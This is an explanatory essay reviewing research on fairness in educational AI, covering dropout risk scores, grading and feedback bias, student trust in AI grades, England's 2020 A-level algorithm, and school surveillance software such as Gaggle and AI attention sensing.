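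Nobody has to have put prejudice into the model for this to happen. If *d* is a group's dropout rate, *r* is the share of dropouts the model finds and *p* is the share of its flags that are right, then:

share of staying students wrongly flagged = *d* / (1 − *d*) × *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With *r* and *p* both at 60%, the last two terms multiply to 0.4 in each group. The whole difference in wrong-flag rates therefore comes from the first term, which is 0.43 in group A and 0.11 in group B. As long as the dropout rates differ, the wrong-flag rates can be equal only if *r* or *p* differs between the groups or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

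The college could flag more students in group B until 17.1% of those who will stay are wrongly flagged, as in group A. That would mean 154 false alarms. Even if the flags caught all 100 dropouts in group B, only 39% of the 254 flags would be right, compared with 60% in group A. Alternatively, the college could raise the threshold for flagging students in group A, which would reduce false alarms but generally miss more students who need help.

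The college could instead flag the same share of each group, which researchers call statistical parity. If it flags 200 students in each, at least 100 of the 300 future dropouts in group A get no help, and at least 100 of the flags in group B are wrong. McConvey and colleagues cite proofs by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups have different underlying rates.

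Despite the mathematics, the college can still make its risk score fairer, and complaints about the score can be valid. A more accurate model would shrink all the gaps, and so would reducing the dropout rate in group A. The college also has to decide which mistake is worse, based on what it does with the flags. If a flag brings only an offer of help, I think the college should worry most about the students it misses. If advisers use flags to steer students away from difficult courses, false alarms matter more.

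The figures can also be misleading, because a correct flag counts as a false alarm when it leads to help that keeps a student from dropping out.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Colleges often buy these systems from companies that don't let them see or change the model, so they can only adjust its scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of doing this with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they built a similar model that predicted success from what the college knows when a student enrols, such as school marks, age, gender and part of the postcode. They then treated this model as if they couldn't see or change it.

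The six methods moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of the methods made things worse because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, and so made corrections in favour of groups that were already doing well. McConvey and colleagues call the overall result "fairness theatre", because the figures on a college's dashboard can look more equal while the students who need help still don't get it.

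Very small groups remained badly served. The college's data combined non-binary students, students who preferred not to state their gender and students with missing records into a single category. These 154 people had little in common, and there were too few of them to measure error rates reliably. First-generation status was missing for more than half of all students, so the researchers couldn't check whether the model was fair to first-generation students like the one in their own example.

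The study covers only one college, and the error rates might be different in a real vendor's system. But even if the errors were equalised, an adviser still wouldn't know which of the students predicted to fail needed help, or what kind, because the college counts anyone who doesn't complete their programme within the time allowed as a failure. That includes students who transfer to another institution, as well as those who run out of money or fail every exam.

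### Are teachers any fairer?

A biased AI model might still be an improvement if it replaced a more biased person. Teachers have biases too. Adamczyk and colleagues cite studies in which teachers expected less of students from poorer families and ethnic minorities even when those students did equally well, and in which disadvantaged students were less likely to get a place in a demanding programme. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that teachers, especially white teachers, praise minority students too much and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The LLMs in their audit did much the same, which isn't surprising, since they learned from text that people wrote.

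The models' biases don't exactly match teachers' biases. Teachers tend to underestimate Black students' potential, but the models in the counselling study recommended more ambitious colleges to Black girls than to a student with no label. Adamczyk and colleagues think this probably comes from overcorrection in training.

None of these audits tested teachers on the same essays or descriptions, so they can't show whether the models are more or less biased than the people they might replace. Teachers and models probably vary so much that there is no single answer. A useful comparison would be to give a few hundred teachers the essays from Tan and colleagues' audit, with the same labels, and count the same words in their responses.

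Models and teachers differ in some ways that don't depend on how biased each is on average. A model is much easier to test, because a researcher can submit the same essay a thousand times with different labels, while a teacher would notice the repetition. A model can also mark an essay without knowing anything about the student, but Dana's teacher can't forget a year of lessons with her. On the other hand, a student who has one unfair teacher will usually have a different one next year, but if all her teachers use the same model, she will face the same bias in every class.

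Most schools are probably choosing between a teacher alone and a teacher with an AI draft. A careful teacher could notice that the comments on one student's essay are all praise and add some criticism. But Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes. The pattern also appears only across many students, so a teacher who looks at one essay at a time can't see it, and it took an audit to find it.

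### Unequal schools

Even a fair model could widen the gap between students if some schools are better prepared to use it. Christopher Campos of the University of Chicago and John Singleton of the University of Rochester surveyed about 1,200 American principals from December 2025 to February 2026 (*AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools*, Chicago Booth Review, 2026). In the survey, 58% of principals reported that their school had no written AI policy, and 76% reported that it had no contract for AI tutoring.

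Campos and Singleton combined seven measures, including written policy and teacher training, into an index of how far each school had built AI into its work. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower, whether the researchers measured disadvantage by lunch subsidies, test scores or neighbourhood income. Private and charter schools also scored lower than traditional public schools, so the gap isn't simply between rich and poor.

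Fewer than 2% of the 70,000 schools the researchers contacted are in the final sample. Principals interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, which could make schools in general look better prepared than they are. The researchers did weight the sample to represent schools nationally, and randomly varied the payment to see whether principals who needed more persuading gave different answers.

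A low score on the index isn't necessarily bad for students, because some uses of AI harm learning, and a school that has bought no AI tutor may have avoided a poor one. The lack of rules and training worries me more, because students can use general-purpose chatbots whatever their school provides.

School district size explained about a third of the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged schools, more than any other factor examined. A large district can write one policy and organise training for all its schools, while a small one may have nobody to do either. Principals' belief in AI, enthusiastic teachers and available money all predicted a higher score, but they didn't explain why disadvantaged schools were behind. Giving every school more money or encouragement might therefore raise the average without narrowing the gap much. Sharing policies and training across small districts seems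 more likely to narrow it, though the survey didn't test this.

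## When do students accept an AI's judgement of their work as fair?

A student who sees only her own mark may accept a biased one without noticing. She may also reject an accurate mark because a machine gave it.

In *Can students judge like experts?*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) assessed 979 pieces of feedback against a rubric and found that AI feedback was about as good as feedback from people. But when 472 science and engineering students judged feedback, their ratings depended largely on how credible they thought the provider was, not on the quality of the feedback.

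Students can also misjudge a grader's mistakes. In 2021 Hsu, Li and colleagues studied a college computing course in which an AI system marked short answers for homework and exam credit, with about 90% accuracy. Students overestimated how often it marked correct answers wrong, and those with higher estimates were more likely to think it unfair. Mistakes in students' favour may do more harm. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023) found that wrong answers marked right harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect an error, while right answers marked wrong harmed only some students, according to a summary in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026).

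### The same grade from a teacher or an AI

Researchers can test whether students object to the grade or to the grader by keeping the grade the same and changing only who supposedly gave it. Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 250 Chinese seventh-graders to imagine getting 6 out of 10 on maths exercises from either their maths teacher or an AI system. The average fairness rating was 3.58 out of 5 for the teacher and 2.99 for the AI. Average willingness to accept the grade was 4.48 out of 7 for the teacher and 3.47 for the AI. These gaps are about 0.6 and 0.75 standard deviations (partial η² of 0.095 and 0.14), which is large for such a small change to the scenario.

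The study had a serious weakness, though. It gave each of four school classes a different version of the story, so a class that happened to like its maths teacher could have produced part of the gap.

Chai, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, found instead that Chinese undergraduates considered AI a fairer grader than a teacher. In their first study, 172 students read about an oral test, a grade for class performance and a final paper, and rated AI as fairer for all three, by 0.28 to 0.62 points on a seven-point scale (η² from 0.02 to 0.08). The gap was widest for class performance, where a teacher probably has the most room for favouritism. A second study, with 149 students, suggested that they preferred AI largely because they thought its criteria and information were more open.

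Several differences could explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' pupils were younger, imagined a disappointing mark and compared the AI with a teacher they saw regularly. The undergraduates had no mark to be disappointed by, and they rated an unnamed teacher and an AI side by side, which may have prompted them to think about human bias. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

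Experiments with real feedback more often find that students favour human feedback. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters* by Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy (2025), students rated feedback before and after learning its source. Ratings of the AI feedback fell after the disclosure, and more students preferred the human feedback. The study's 472 participants were apparently the same students as in the rubric study, so the two are not independent evidence. An earlier paper from the same group, *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024), reports that students who guessed the source wrongly tended to rate AI feedback higher. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, a 2026 conference paper, 73 students rated the two kinds of feedback about equally until they learned the source. Ratings of the AI feedback then fell, and ratings of the teacher's feedback rose.

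Across studies, it is uncertain whether students on average view human feedback more favourably than AI feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimated the difference in students' perceptions at 0.20 standard deviations in favour of human feedback. The confidence interval ran from 0.67 in favour of human feedback to 0.27 in favour of AI.

Students' preference for people over AI may be partly justified. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), students improved their programming assignments more with an instructor's feedback than with GPT-4's, even though they did not know which they had received.

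### Does the label change what students do?

A student may rate AI feedback lower and still use it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), a study of trainee teachers, notes that it is unclear whether bias against a source affects only what students think of the feedback or also how they use it.

In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 adults a coding tutorial with comments on their work at four points. The same LLM wrote all the comments, but the researchers told about a third of the participants that a human teaching assistant had written them. This group spent about 16 minutes on each module, compared with 12 minutes for people who waited equally long for comments labelled as AI, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. The difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. The groups did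 not differ significantly in how helpful they rated the comments, so asking only for opinions would have missed the possible effect on effort.

However, 23 of the 50 people in the "human" group did not believe the label. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew their comments came from AI, and 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Believers may have been more trusting or more interested to begin with, although the earlier survey showed no such difference. The extra time believers spent and the time lost among doubters roughly cancel out. So a teacher who passes off AI comments as her own might gain some effort from students who believe her but lose about as much from those who don't.

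The stated source of feedback may matter less when the feedback is detailed. Morris and Maes cite a 2008 experiment in which detailed comments improved college students' essays whether the students thought the comments came from an instructor or a computer.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), one person tutored 27 computing students twice by text, once as a human and once posing as an AI. The students felt equally competent after both sessions. They reported a closer relationship with the "human" (a median of 19 out of 24, compared with 16), but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers did not check whether students believed the labels, and some students said the "human" sounded like AI.

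Two students in that study excused the tutor's mistakes in different ways. When the "human" rejected a correct answer, one said, "We humans make mistakes." When the "AI" accepted a wrong answer, another put it down to AI having a poor memory. If this is common, students may forgive a teacher's mistake as a one-off but expect an AI to repeat its mistake, though two remarks are only enough to suggest this.

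### Comparing two grades for one's own project

Students who judge an imagined grade haven't put in any work for it. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) had ChatGPT grade the final projects of 27 students in an American computing course. Teaching assistants had already graded the projects with the same rubric. The students then compared the two sets of feedback, knowing which came from ChatGPT.

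Sixty per cent of students thought the human assistant's feedback was fairer, even though the AI gave higher grades overall, and 55% trusted the assistant more. However, 57% found the AI's feedback clearer. Students who preferred the assistants said the assistants understood a student's effort and knew about requirements that weren't in the rubric. One group complained that the AI had marked features of their program as missing and given them 29 out of 68.

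The study can't establish that most students find human grading fairer. About 16 of its 27 students (60%) did, but even if they were a random sample of computing students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. They were also all from one course, and the AI's grade was an extra one, given after the real grade. The study is more useful for the reasons students gave, because a teacher can check whether an AI grader really does miss parts of a project.

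Students may be more comfortable with AI grading when staff are involved. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a class of about 24 had four assessments graded with AI help. They rated the grading 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 on questions that included fairness and trust, and mildly preferred it to manual grading. Nobody asked for a regrade, but with so few students, this could mean either that the grades were accurate or that nobody wanted to complain.

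### How much explanation helps

People often suggest explaining how the computer reached a grade. The idea that some explanation restores trust, but more can erode it, comes largely from Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). The research began with an incident in a large university class, where students were upset that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor published both the original and corrected grades.

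Kizilcec tested this in an online course where learners graded each other's essays and an algorithm corrected for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. The 103 participants first graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. One group then saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of how the algorithm worked, and a third saw all of this plus the original grades from their peers and the adjustments. Kizilcec combined participants' answers to follow-up questions into a trust score from 0 to 6.

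| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and short explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read only the short explanation. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the bad result. But the six groups averaged only 17 people, and the short explanation closed the gap in trust partly because trust was lower among learners who got the grade they expected. The short explanation also presented the algorithm as a way of removing bias, so it was an argument for the system as well as a description of it.

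Later experiments give partial support. In Chai and colleagues' third study, with 145 students, an explanation raised fairness ratings by about one and a half to two points out of seven, which was far more than the difference between AI and teacher. The preference for AI mostly disappeared when both explained the grade. (For the oral test, the paper calls the remaining gap non-significant, but the statistic it reports, t = 2.42, would normally count as significant.)

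In Zhang and colleagues' study of seventh-graders, explaining that the pupil had skipped steps raised the teacher's fairness rating from 3.17 to 3.99 but the AI's only from 2.86 to 3.11, which widened the gap between them. The researchers suggest that pupils may take a teacher's reasons as a sign of care and the AI's as the mechanical application of a rule. Only one class saw each version, so the result needs repeating.

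Orgill and colleagues used a working AI grader to test the effect of an explanation. They told 81 students how the grader worked and how accurate it had been on earlier answers, and told 74 others only that an AI would grade them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated its accuracy at 0.90 and the others at 0.59. This difference (p = 0.03) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the survey's nine questions. The informed students may also have been repeating what they had just read about the grader's accuracy. They were no more willing than the others to let it grade their exams (0.78, compared with 0.84).

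None of these later experiments compared a short explanation with a fuller one, so the claim that too much information erodes trust in a grade still depends heavily on the 30 people in Kizilcec's third group.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18 to get into university. When the government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to award grades instead. The formula was much simpler than modern AI, but it raised the same question of when students will accept a computed judgement.

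Schools sent in two things for each subject: the grade they thought each student would have got, and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual worried that teachers would be generous. For larger groups, it therefore set aside the teachers' grades and kept only the ranking. It then worked out how many of each grade the school should receive, mainly from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. For each grade, the central calculation was:

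school's share of the grade in 2020 = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's earlier students who got that grade. *q* is the share of the 2020 students expected to get it, given their exam results at 16, and *p* is the share of the earlier students expected to get it on the same basis. *r* is the share of the 2020 students whose results at 16 were available.

Suppose a college has 20 history students, and 10% of its past history students got an A but none got an A*, the top grade. This year's students did a little better at 16, so *q* is 16% and *p* is 12% for an A. If *r* is 0.75, the college's share of A grades rises to 13%, or between two and three students. For an A*, *q* might be 3% and *p* 2%, which gives a share of 0.75%, or less than a sixth of one student. The student ranked first would almost certainly get an A, however good she was, because no past history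 student at the college had done better. At a college where some students usually failed, the student the teachers had ranked last could get a fail.

Her own results at 16 helped set the range of grades for the whole group but did not affect her place in it. The formula used none of her A-level work. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

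When the results came out on 13 August, 39% of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Strong students at schools with weak past results were most at risk of being marked down, as were students at schools that were improving quickly. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades, because a few past results are a poor guide, and slightly larger groups got grades based partly on their teachers' grades. This helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. By Ofqual's figures, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which usually teach large groups.

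Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government backed down, giving each student the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

Ofqual had reason for its approach, since the teachers' grades were generous. After the reversal, the share of A and A* grades in England was about 38%, up from about 25% in 2019. Ofqual also checked results for different groups of students and reported that the process had not introduced bias. But a model can get a school's overall results about right and still be wrong about many of its students. In Ofqual's tests on the 2019 exams, the method matched students' actual grades only around 60% of the time in many subjects.

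Many of the objections were about the procedure. Nobody had looked at a student's work before lowering her grade, and the grade was limited by how strangers had done in earlier years. Explaining the method could not fix this. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, but understanding the formula better only showed a student more clearly that other people's results had capped hers. The learners in Kizilcec's study, by contrast, read about a correction meant to protect them from unfair graders.

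The reversal changed the source of the grades and raised them at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the procedure mattered compared with the lower grades. The protests largely stopped, even though students still had no exam and could not appeal against their teachers' academic judgement. If the formula had raised 39% of grades instead of lowering them, far fewer people would probably have read about how it worked.

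### A usable appeal

Students in 2020 could not appeal themselves; their school had to do it, on narrow grounds such as an error in the data or evidence that its earlier students were not a fair comparison. A student could not argue that she was better than the formula assumed. Two days before the results, the government promised that students could use their mock exam grades in an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day.

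Being able to appeal may partly explain why students in other studies seemed untroubled by automatic grading. The students in Orgill and colleagues' experiment were already used to it and could ask staff to correct a grade. The researchers suggest that students may accept an imperfect grader, even for exams, if they can get its mistakes corrected.

Students may find it easier to challenge an AI's grade than a teacher's. In EdSurge's *I built an AI grading tool*, a teacher reports that a student "will challenge the AI long before he'll challenge me". The tool sometimes took off points because a screenshot had cut off part of the page, and the teacher gave them back. The teacher recommends regrading any contested work by hand. This is one teacher's account, and a challenge only helps if the teacher is willing to overrule the tool. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged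 by teachers* reports an experiment in which teachers were less likely to correct a wrongly harsh grade if it carried an AI label.

Even a good appeals process corrects only the mistakes that students notice and want to change. Few students will appeal a mark that is too high, although in the 2023 study wrong answers marked right did more harm to learning than right answers marked wrong.

### Why some students prefer a machine

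For some students, the lack of a person is an advantage. Five of the 27 students in Vu and colleagues' study felt more pressure or anxiety with the tutor they thought was human. One said of the AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." Another held back questions to avoid overwhelming the human tutor. One student, though, said the pressure made them try harder.

Henderson, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback*, found that university students saw asking AI for feedback as less risky than asking a teacher. The students also worried about the AI's reliability and its knowledge of their subject and course. A student could reasonably want AI feedback on an embarrassing first draft but still want a person to decide the final grade.

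Students can also benefit or suffer from being unknown to the grader. A student with a bad reputation may hope that an AI will judge only the essay, while one of Riahi and colleagues' students preferred the assistants because they "understand my effort and improvement". Schools can get some of the benefit of impersonal marking without AI by having teachers mark work with the names removed.

An AI can remove the embarrassment of asking for help, which anonymous marking does not do, but only if the exchange stays private. It may not stay private if the chatbot belongs to the school.

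## What do AI systems collect about students, and how do students respond to being watched?

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a wellness chatbot that schools offer to students and that screens everything they type for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment. When it detects a possible risk, the bot asks the student whether she is in danger. If she confirms a severe problem, it directs her to a hotline, helps her write a safety plan, and sends school staff an email and a text message. If she says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This could help students who would never have gone to a counsellor, but it means they can't discuss these subjects with the bot in confidence.

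Most educational software collects data less visibly. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) reports that the average American school district used 2,982 different digital tools in the 2024–25 school year, and the average student used 48. Each tool may have its own company, user agreement and database.

| What a system records | What software may infer from it | Who may see the result |
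|---|---|---|
| Essays, emails and searches | Risk of suicide or violence, use of AI | Monitoring company, school staff, sometimes police |
| Chatbot conversations | Gaps in knowledge, signs of distress | Chatbot company, and school staff if the school provides the chatbot |
| Clicks, timing and answers | Knowledge, effort, risk of dropping out | Teachers, counsellors, software company |
| Voice | Reading mistakes and fluency | Teachers, software company |
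| Gaze | Attention | Teachers, or only the tutoring program |
| Face | Confusion, boredom, suspected cheating | Teachers, exam staff |

Some products can't work without the data they collect. Amira, a reading tutor for young children, couldn't correct a child's reading without listening to it. A camera used to detect boredom is harder to justify, because the student could learn the same material without it.

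A system can record a glance fairly reliably, but it can only guess what the glance means. If Dana looks away from her screen for ten seconds, she may be distracted or she may be thinking about bread prices. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) asked students to finish stories about classrooms where AI observes everyone. In one story, the system reports that a student is bored when he is tired from a late shift. In another, it detects a lack of confidence that really comes from sitting near a crush. More accurate software would not remove the problem, because a system that correctly identified the crush would be even more intrusive.

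### An experiment on AI sensing

AI sensing means inferring a student's attention or emotion from cameras or other sensors. The most detailed test of how students react to it is *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 132 students at Australian universities, recruited through Prolific, each watched six videos of a learning task on a screen and imagined using the system shown.

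In the first two videos, the student got either a hint on the screen or an alert that a teacher would soon come over, with no mention of sensing. The other four videos offered the same two kinds of help, but the students learned that software was tracking their gaze to judge their attention, or their face to judge their emotions. After each video they rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

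Once the students knew about the sensing, their average agreement that the system would make learning easier fell from 3.60 to 2.56, and their average agreement that they would feel anxious rose from 3.03 to 4.22. Eleven of the 12 ratings became significantly worse. The other, agreement that the system would help so much that they wouldn't really learn, hardly changed.

Students' responses to gaze tracking and emotion detection did not differ significantly on any of the statements. Anxiety averaged 4.24 for gaze tracking and 4.19 for emotion detection. The researchers had expected students to mind gaze tracking less, because where someone looks seems less personal than how they feel.

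The kind of help mattered a great deal, as these averages show.

| | Hint, no sensing mentioned | Teacher, no sensing mentioned | Hint, with sensing | Teacher, with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning would be easier | 3.91 | 3.29 | 2.88 | 2.23 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.59 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 1.86 |
| I would feel anxious | 2.22 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 4.50 |
| I would fear making mistakes | 2.33 | 3.68 | 3.54 | 4.10 |

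Students were about as anxious about a system that called a teacher, with no camera mentioned, as they were about one that used a camera but only gave a hint. Much of the discomfort therefore seems to come from other people finding out that a student is struggling. Encrypting the data would not address this concern, which is about social privacy.

The students' written comments support this reading. Twenty-five of them mentioned embarrassment or being judged by others, and one student suggested that the system offer a hint "without anyone knowing". The most common complaint, from 78 students, was that constant monitoring made them uncomfortable. Another 58 comments were about accuracy. An autistic student expected to attract unnecessary attention for having unusual facial expressions and making little eye contact.

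These were university students, though, and some objected that adults should decide for themselves when to ask for help. A sixteen-year-old, who is used to a teacher walking over to her desk, might object less.

### Which concerns came first

The same students then compared six concerns two at a time, choosing the more worrying one in each of the 15 possible pairs. Han and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every concern a strength so that:

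chance of choosing concern A over concern B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

| Concern | Strength |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: no choice about whether and how the technology is used | 0.39 |
| Privacy: no control over private information the technology holds | 0.27 |
| Transparency: not knowing how it evaluates attention and emotions | 0.09 |
| Learning: it does not help students learn effectively | 0.09 |
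| Accuracy: it misjudges when students need help | 0.08 |
| Fairness: it does not treat students equally and fairly | 0.08 |

With these strengths, a student would choose autonomy over privacy about 59% of the time (0.39 / 0.66) and autonomy over fairness about 83% of the time (0.39 / 0.47). The paper describes 0.39 as the highest probability of winning, and concludes that no concern completely overshadows the others. But the six strengths add up to one, so they are shares and not chances of winning a comparison. Autonomy's lead is bigger than that description suggests. (The paper also counts how often each concern won, but its counts add up to 1,995 for 1,980 comparisons, so the model's figures are the better ones to use.)

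"Autonomy" here means consent. The result doesn't show how much students worry about losing the ability to learn without AI, because nobody asked them to rank that.

In a separate set of ratings, students worried more about others learning their emotional states than about a breach of their personal data. Fairness again came last, at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for privacy. The researchers suggest that students may not know much about algorithmic bias, or may have cared more about avoiding the sensing altogether. Another possibility is that bias mainly harms a minority, since a concern that is serious for one student in ten can easily rank last when all ten rate it. A school therefore shouldn't treat this ranking as a reason to neglect fairness.

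Nobody in the experiment used a real system, and the participants were paid online volunteers, all adults with English as their first language. The videos with sensing always came second, so boredom or the contrast with the earlier videos could explain part of the change. The statistical tests treated repeated ratings by the same person as if they came from different people, so the significance levels are unreliable. These problems probably don't account for the whole rise in anxiety, which was more than a point, but a real system could have a smaller effect, especially after students got used to it.

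### Monitoring school accounts and laptops

Gaze tracking is still rare in ordinary classrooms, but software that reads what students type is more common. Hurkadli and Stewart cite a survey in which 88% of American teachers said their school used some kind of software to monitor students' activity. Gaggle, which sells such software, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025).

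Gaggle's software scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it detects possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the matter could be serious, and phone if the danger seems imminent. If nobody at the school answers, the company may ask the police to check on the student.

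Other companies offer fewer checks. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of all 14 school surveillance companies they could find. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock and ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six said they had a human review team. Some of the others may have reviewers but not advertise them.

False alarms are common even with human review. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. A student there said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students were the subject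 of an alert within a year. At the district's arts school, about 25% were, perhaps because students there do more creative writing.

A false alarm rate of two-thirds may be acceptable if each alert leads only to a quiet conversation. A counsellor in Vancouver said alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. Some of the roughly 400 remaining alerts in Lawrence may also have saved a life.

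But alerts can have much worse consequences. In 2023, after friends teased her about her tan, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended. Tennessee had recently passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the school may have had little discretion.

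In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led the authorities to have students hospitalised involuntarily for mental health assessments 72 times, or about once for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in danger, but the figures don't show how many, or how they fared afterwards.

Human review of an AI alert also has to come before anyone acts on it. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a case near Baltimore in which an AI camera system flagged a student's bag of chips as a possible weapon. A school officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at the 16-year-old and handcuffed him.

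Accurate alerts can also do harm. Documents from Vancouver showed that at least six students might have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle, although most staff had found it helpful.

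### Does monitoring prevent suicide or violence?

Schools and companies usually defend monitoring with stories of students it has saved. Officials in Lawrence say the software Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. These accounts deserve some weight, since an alert may lead adults to a student they didn't know was at risk. But they don't show how many students the software missed, or how many would have got help anyway.

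A Time essay on RAND research points out that studies had not examined the missed cases, and that no one had documented what schools and police did after alerts or what happened to the students. KCNonline's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that student journalists in Lawrence tested Gaggle and found that it failed to detect test messages about self-harm. A few test messages can't give an error rate, but they show that the lack of an alert doesn't prove a student is safe.

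The strongest evidence of benefit is a preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. Beacon is a rival product that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm. The study compared 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon steadily with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for population and region.

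This is stronger evidence than anecdotes because the study measured deaths and had a comparison group. But schools chose to buy and keep Beacon, and those that did may also have hired counsellors or recovered faster from the pandemic. According to the preprint itself, causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian (2025) promotes the finding alongside a Missouri district that reported no suicides in four years. That district introduced Beacon together with community programmes for students' physical and emotional needs, so Beacon's effect can't be separated from theirs.

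Vancouver's latest three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, which Bryan and Lurye say is roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 RAND report on the subject, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond. A randomised trial could compare schools given the software with schools given an extra counsellor, but suicides are so rare that it would need a very large number of schools to detect an effect on them. It could more easily measure whether students in crisis got help.

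### Does watching change what students write or ask?

Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop when she found out about Gaggle. She said she was "too scared to be curious" and avoided even questions about her period, in case someone called her into the office.

She may not be unusual. In a 2021 survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, about six in ten students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts because of online monitoring, and about eight in ten said it made them more careful about what they searched for. This caution may sometimes be good, for instance if it stops a student from sending a cruel message. But Ray and Boitey report that students also say surveillance makes them less willing to tell adults about mental health problems or a friend in crisis. If so, monitoring may discourage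 some of the disclosures it is supposed to detect.

These findings all rely on students' reports about themselves. A stronger study would compare searches on school laptops before and after a school tells students about the monitoring. Jonathon Penney made a similar comparison outside education, finding in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This suggests that people change what they look up as well as what they say in surveys, though adults' reading habits are only a rough guide to what a teenager would ask.

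In the 2025 story study, Han and colleagues collected 65 usable stories from students and recent graduates in China and Australia, which suggest how students might respond to cameras. Many of the characters perform for the system. One pretends to understand a lecture and then works through the difficult parts at home, where nobody can see him struggle. Another misbehaves so that the system will predict failure and he can drop algebra. A third asks his classmates to exaggerate their boredom so that a dull professor will improve.

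If students really did this, using the system would make its data less accurate. One participant cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A participant in the 2026 experiment similarly expected to "force myself to look more attentive", and said this would be distracting. However, the stories show what students can imagine people doing, and open rebellion, such as when a student in one story unplugs the monitoring system in front of the class, is probably less common in real life.

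Some students may use monitoring to ask for help. In several stories, a shy student hopes the system will tell the teacher what he can't say himself. A former superintendent near Seattle described a similar case with Gaggle, in which a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them.

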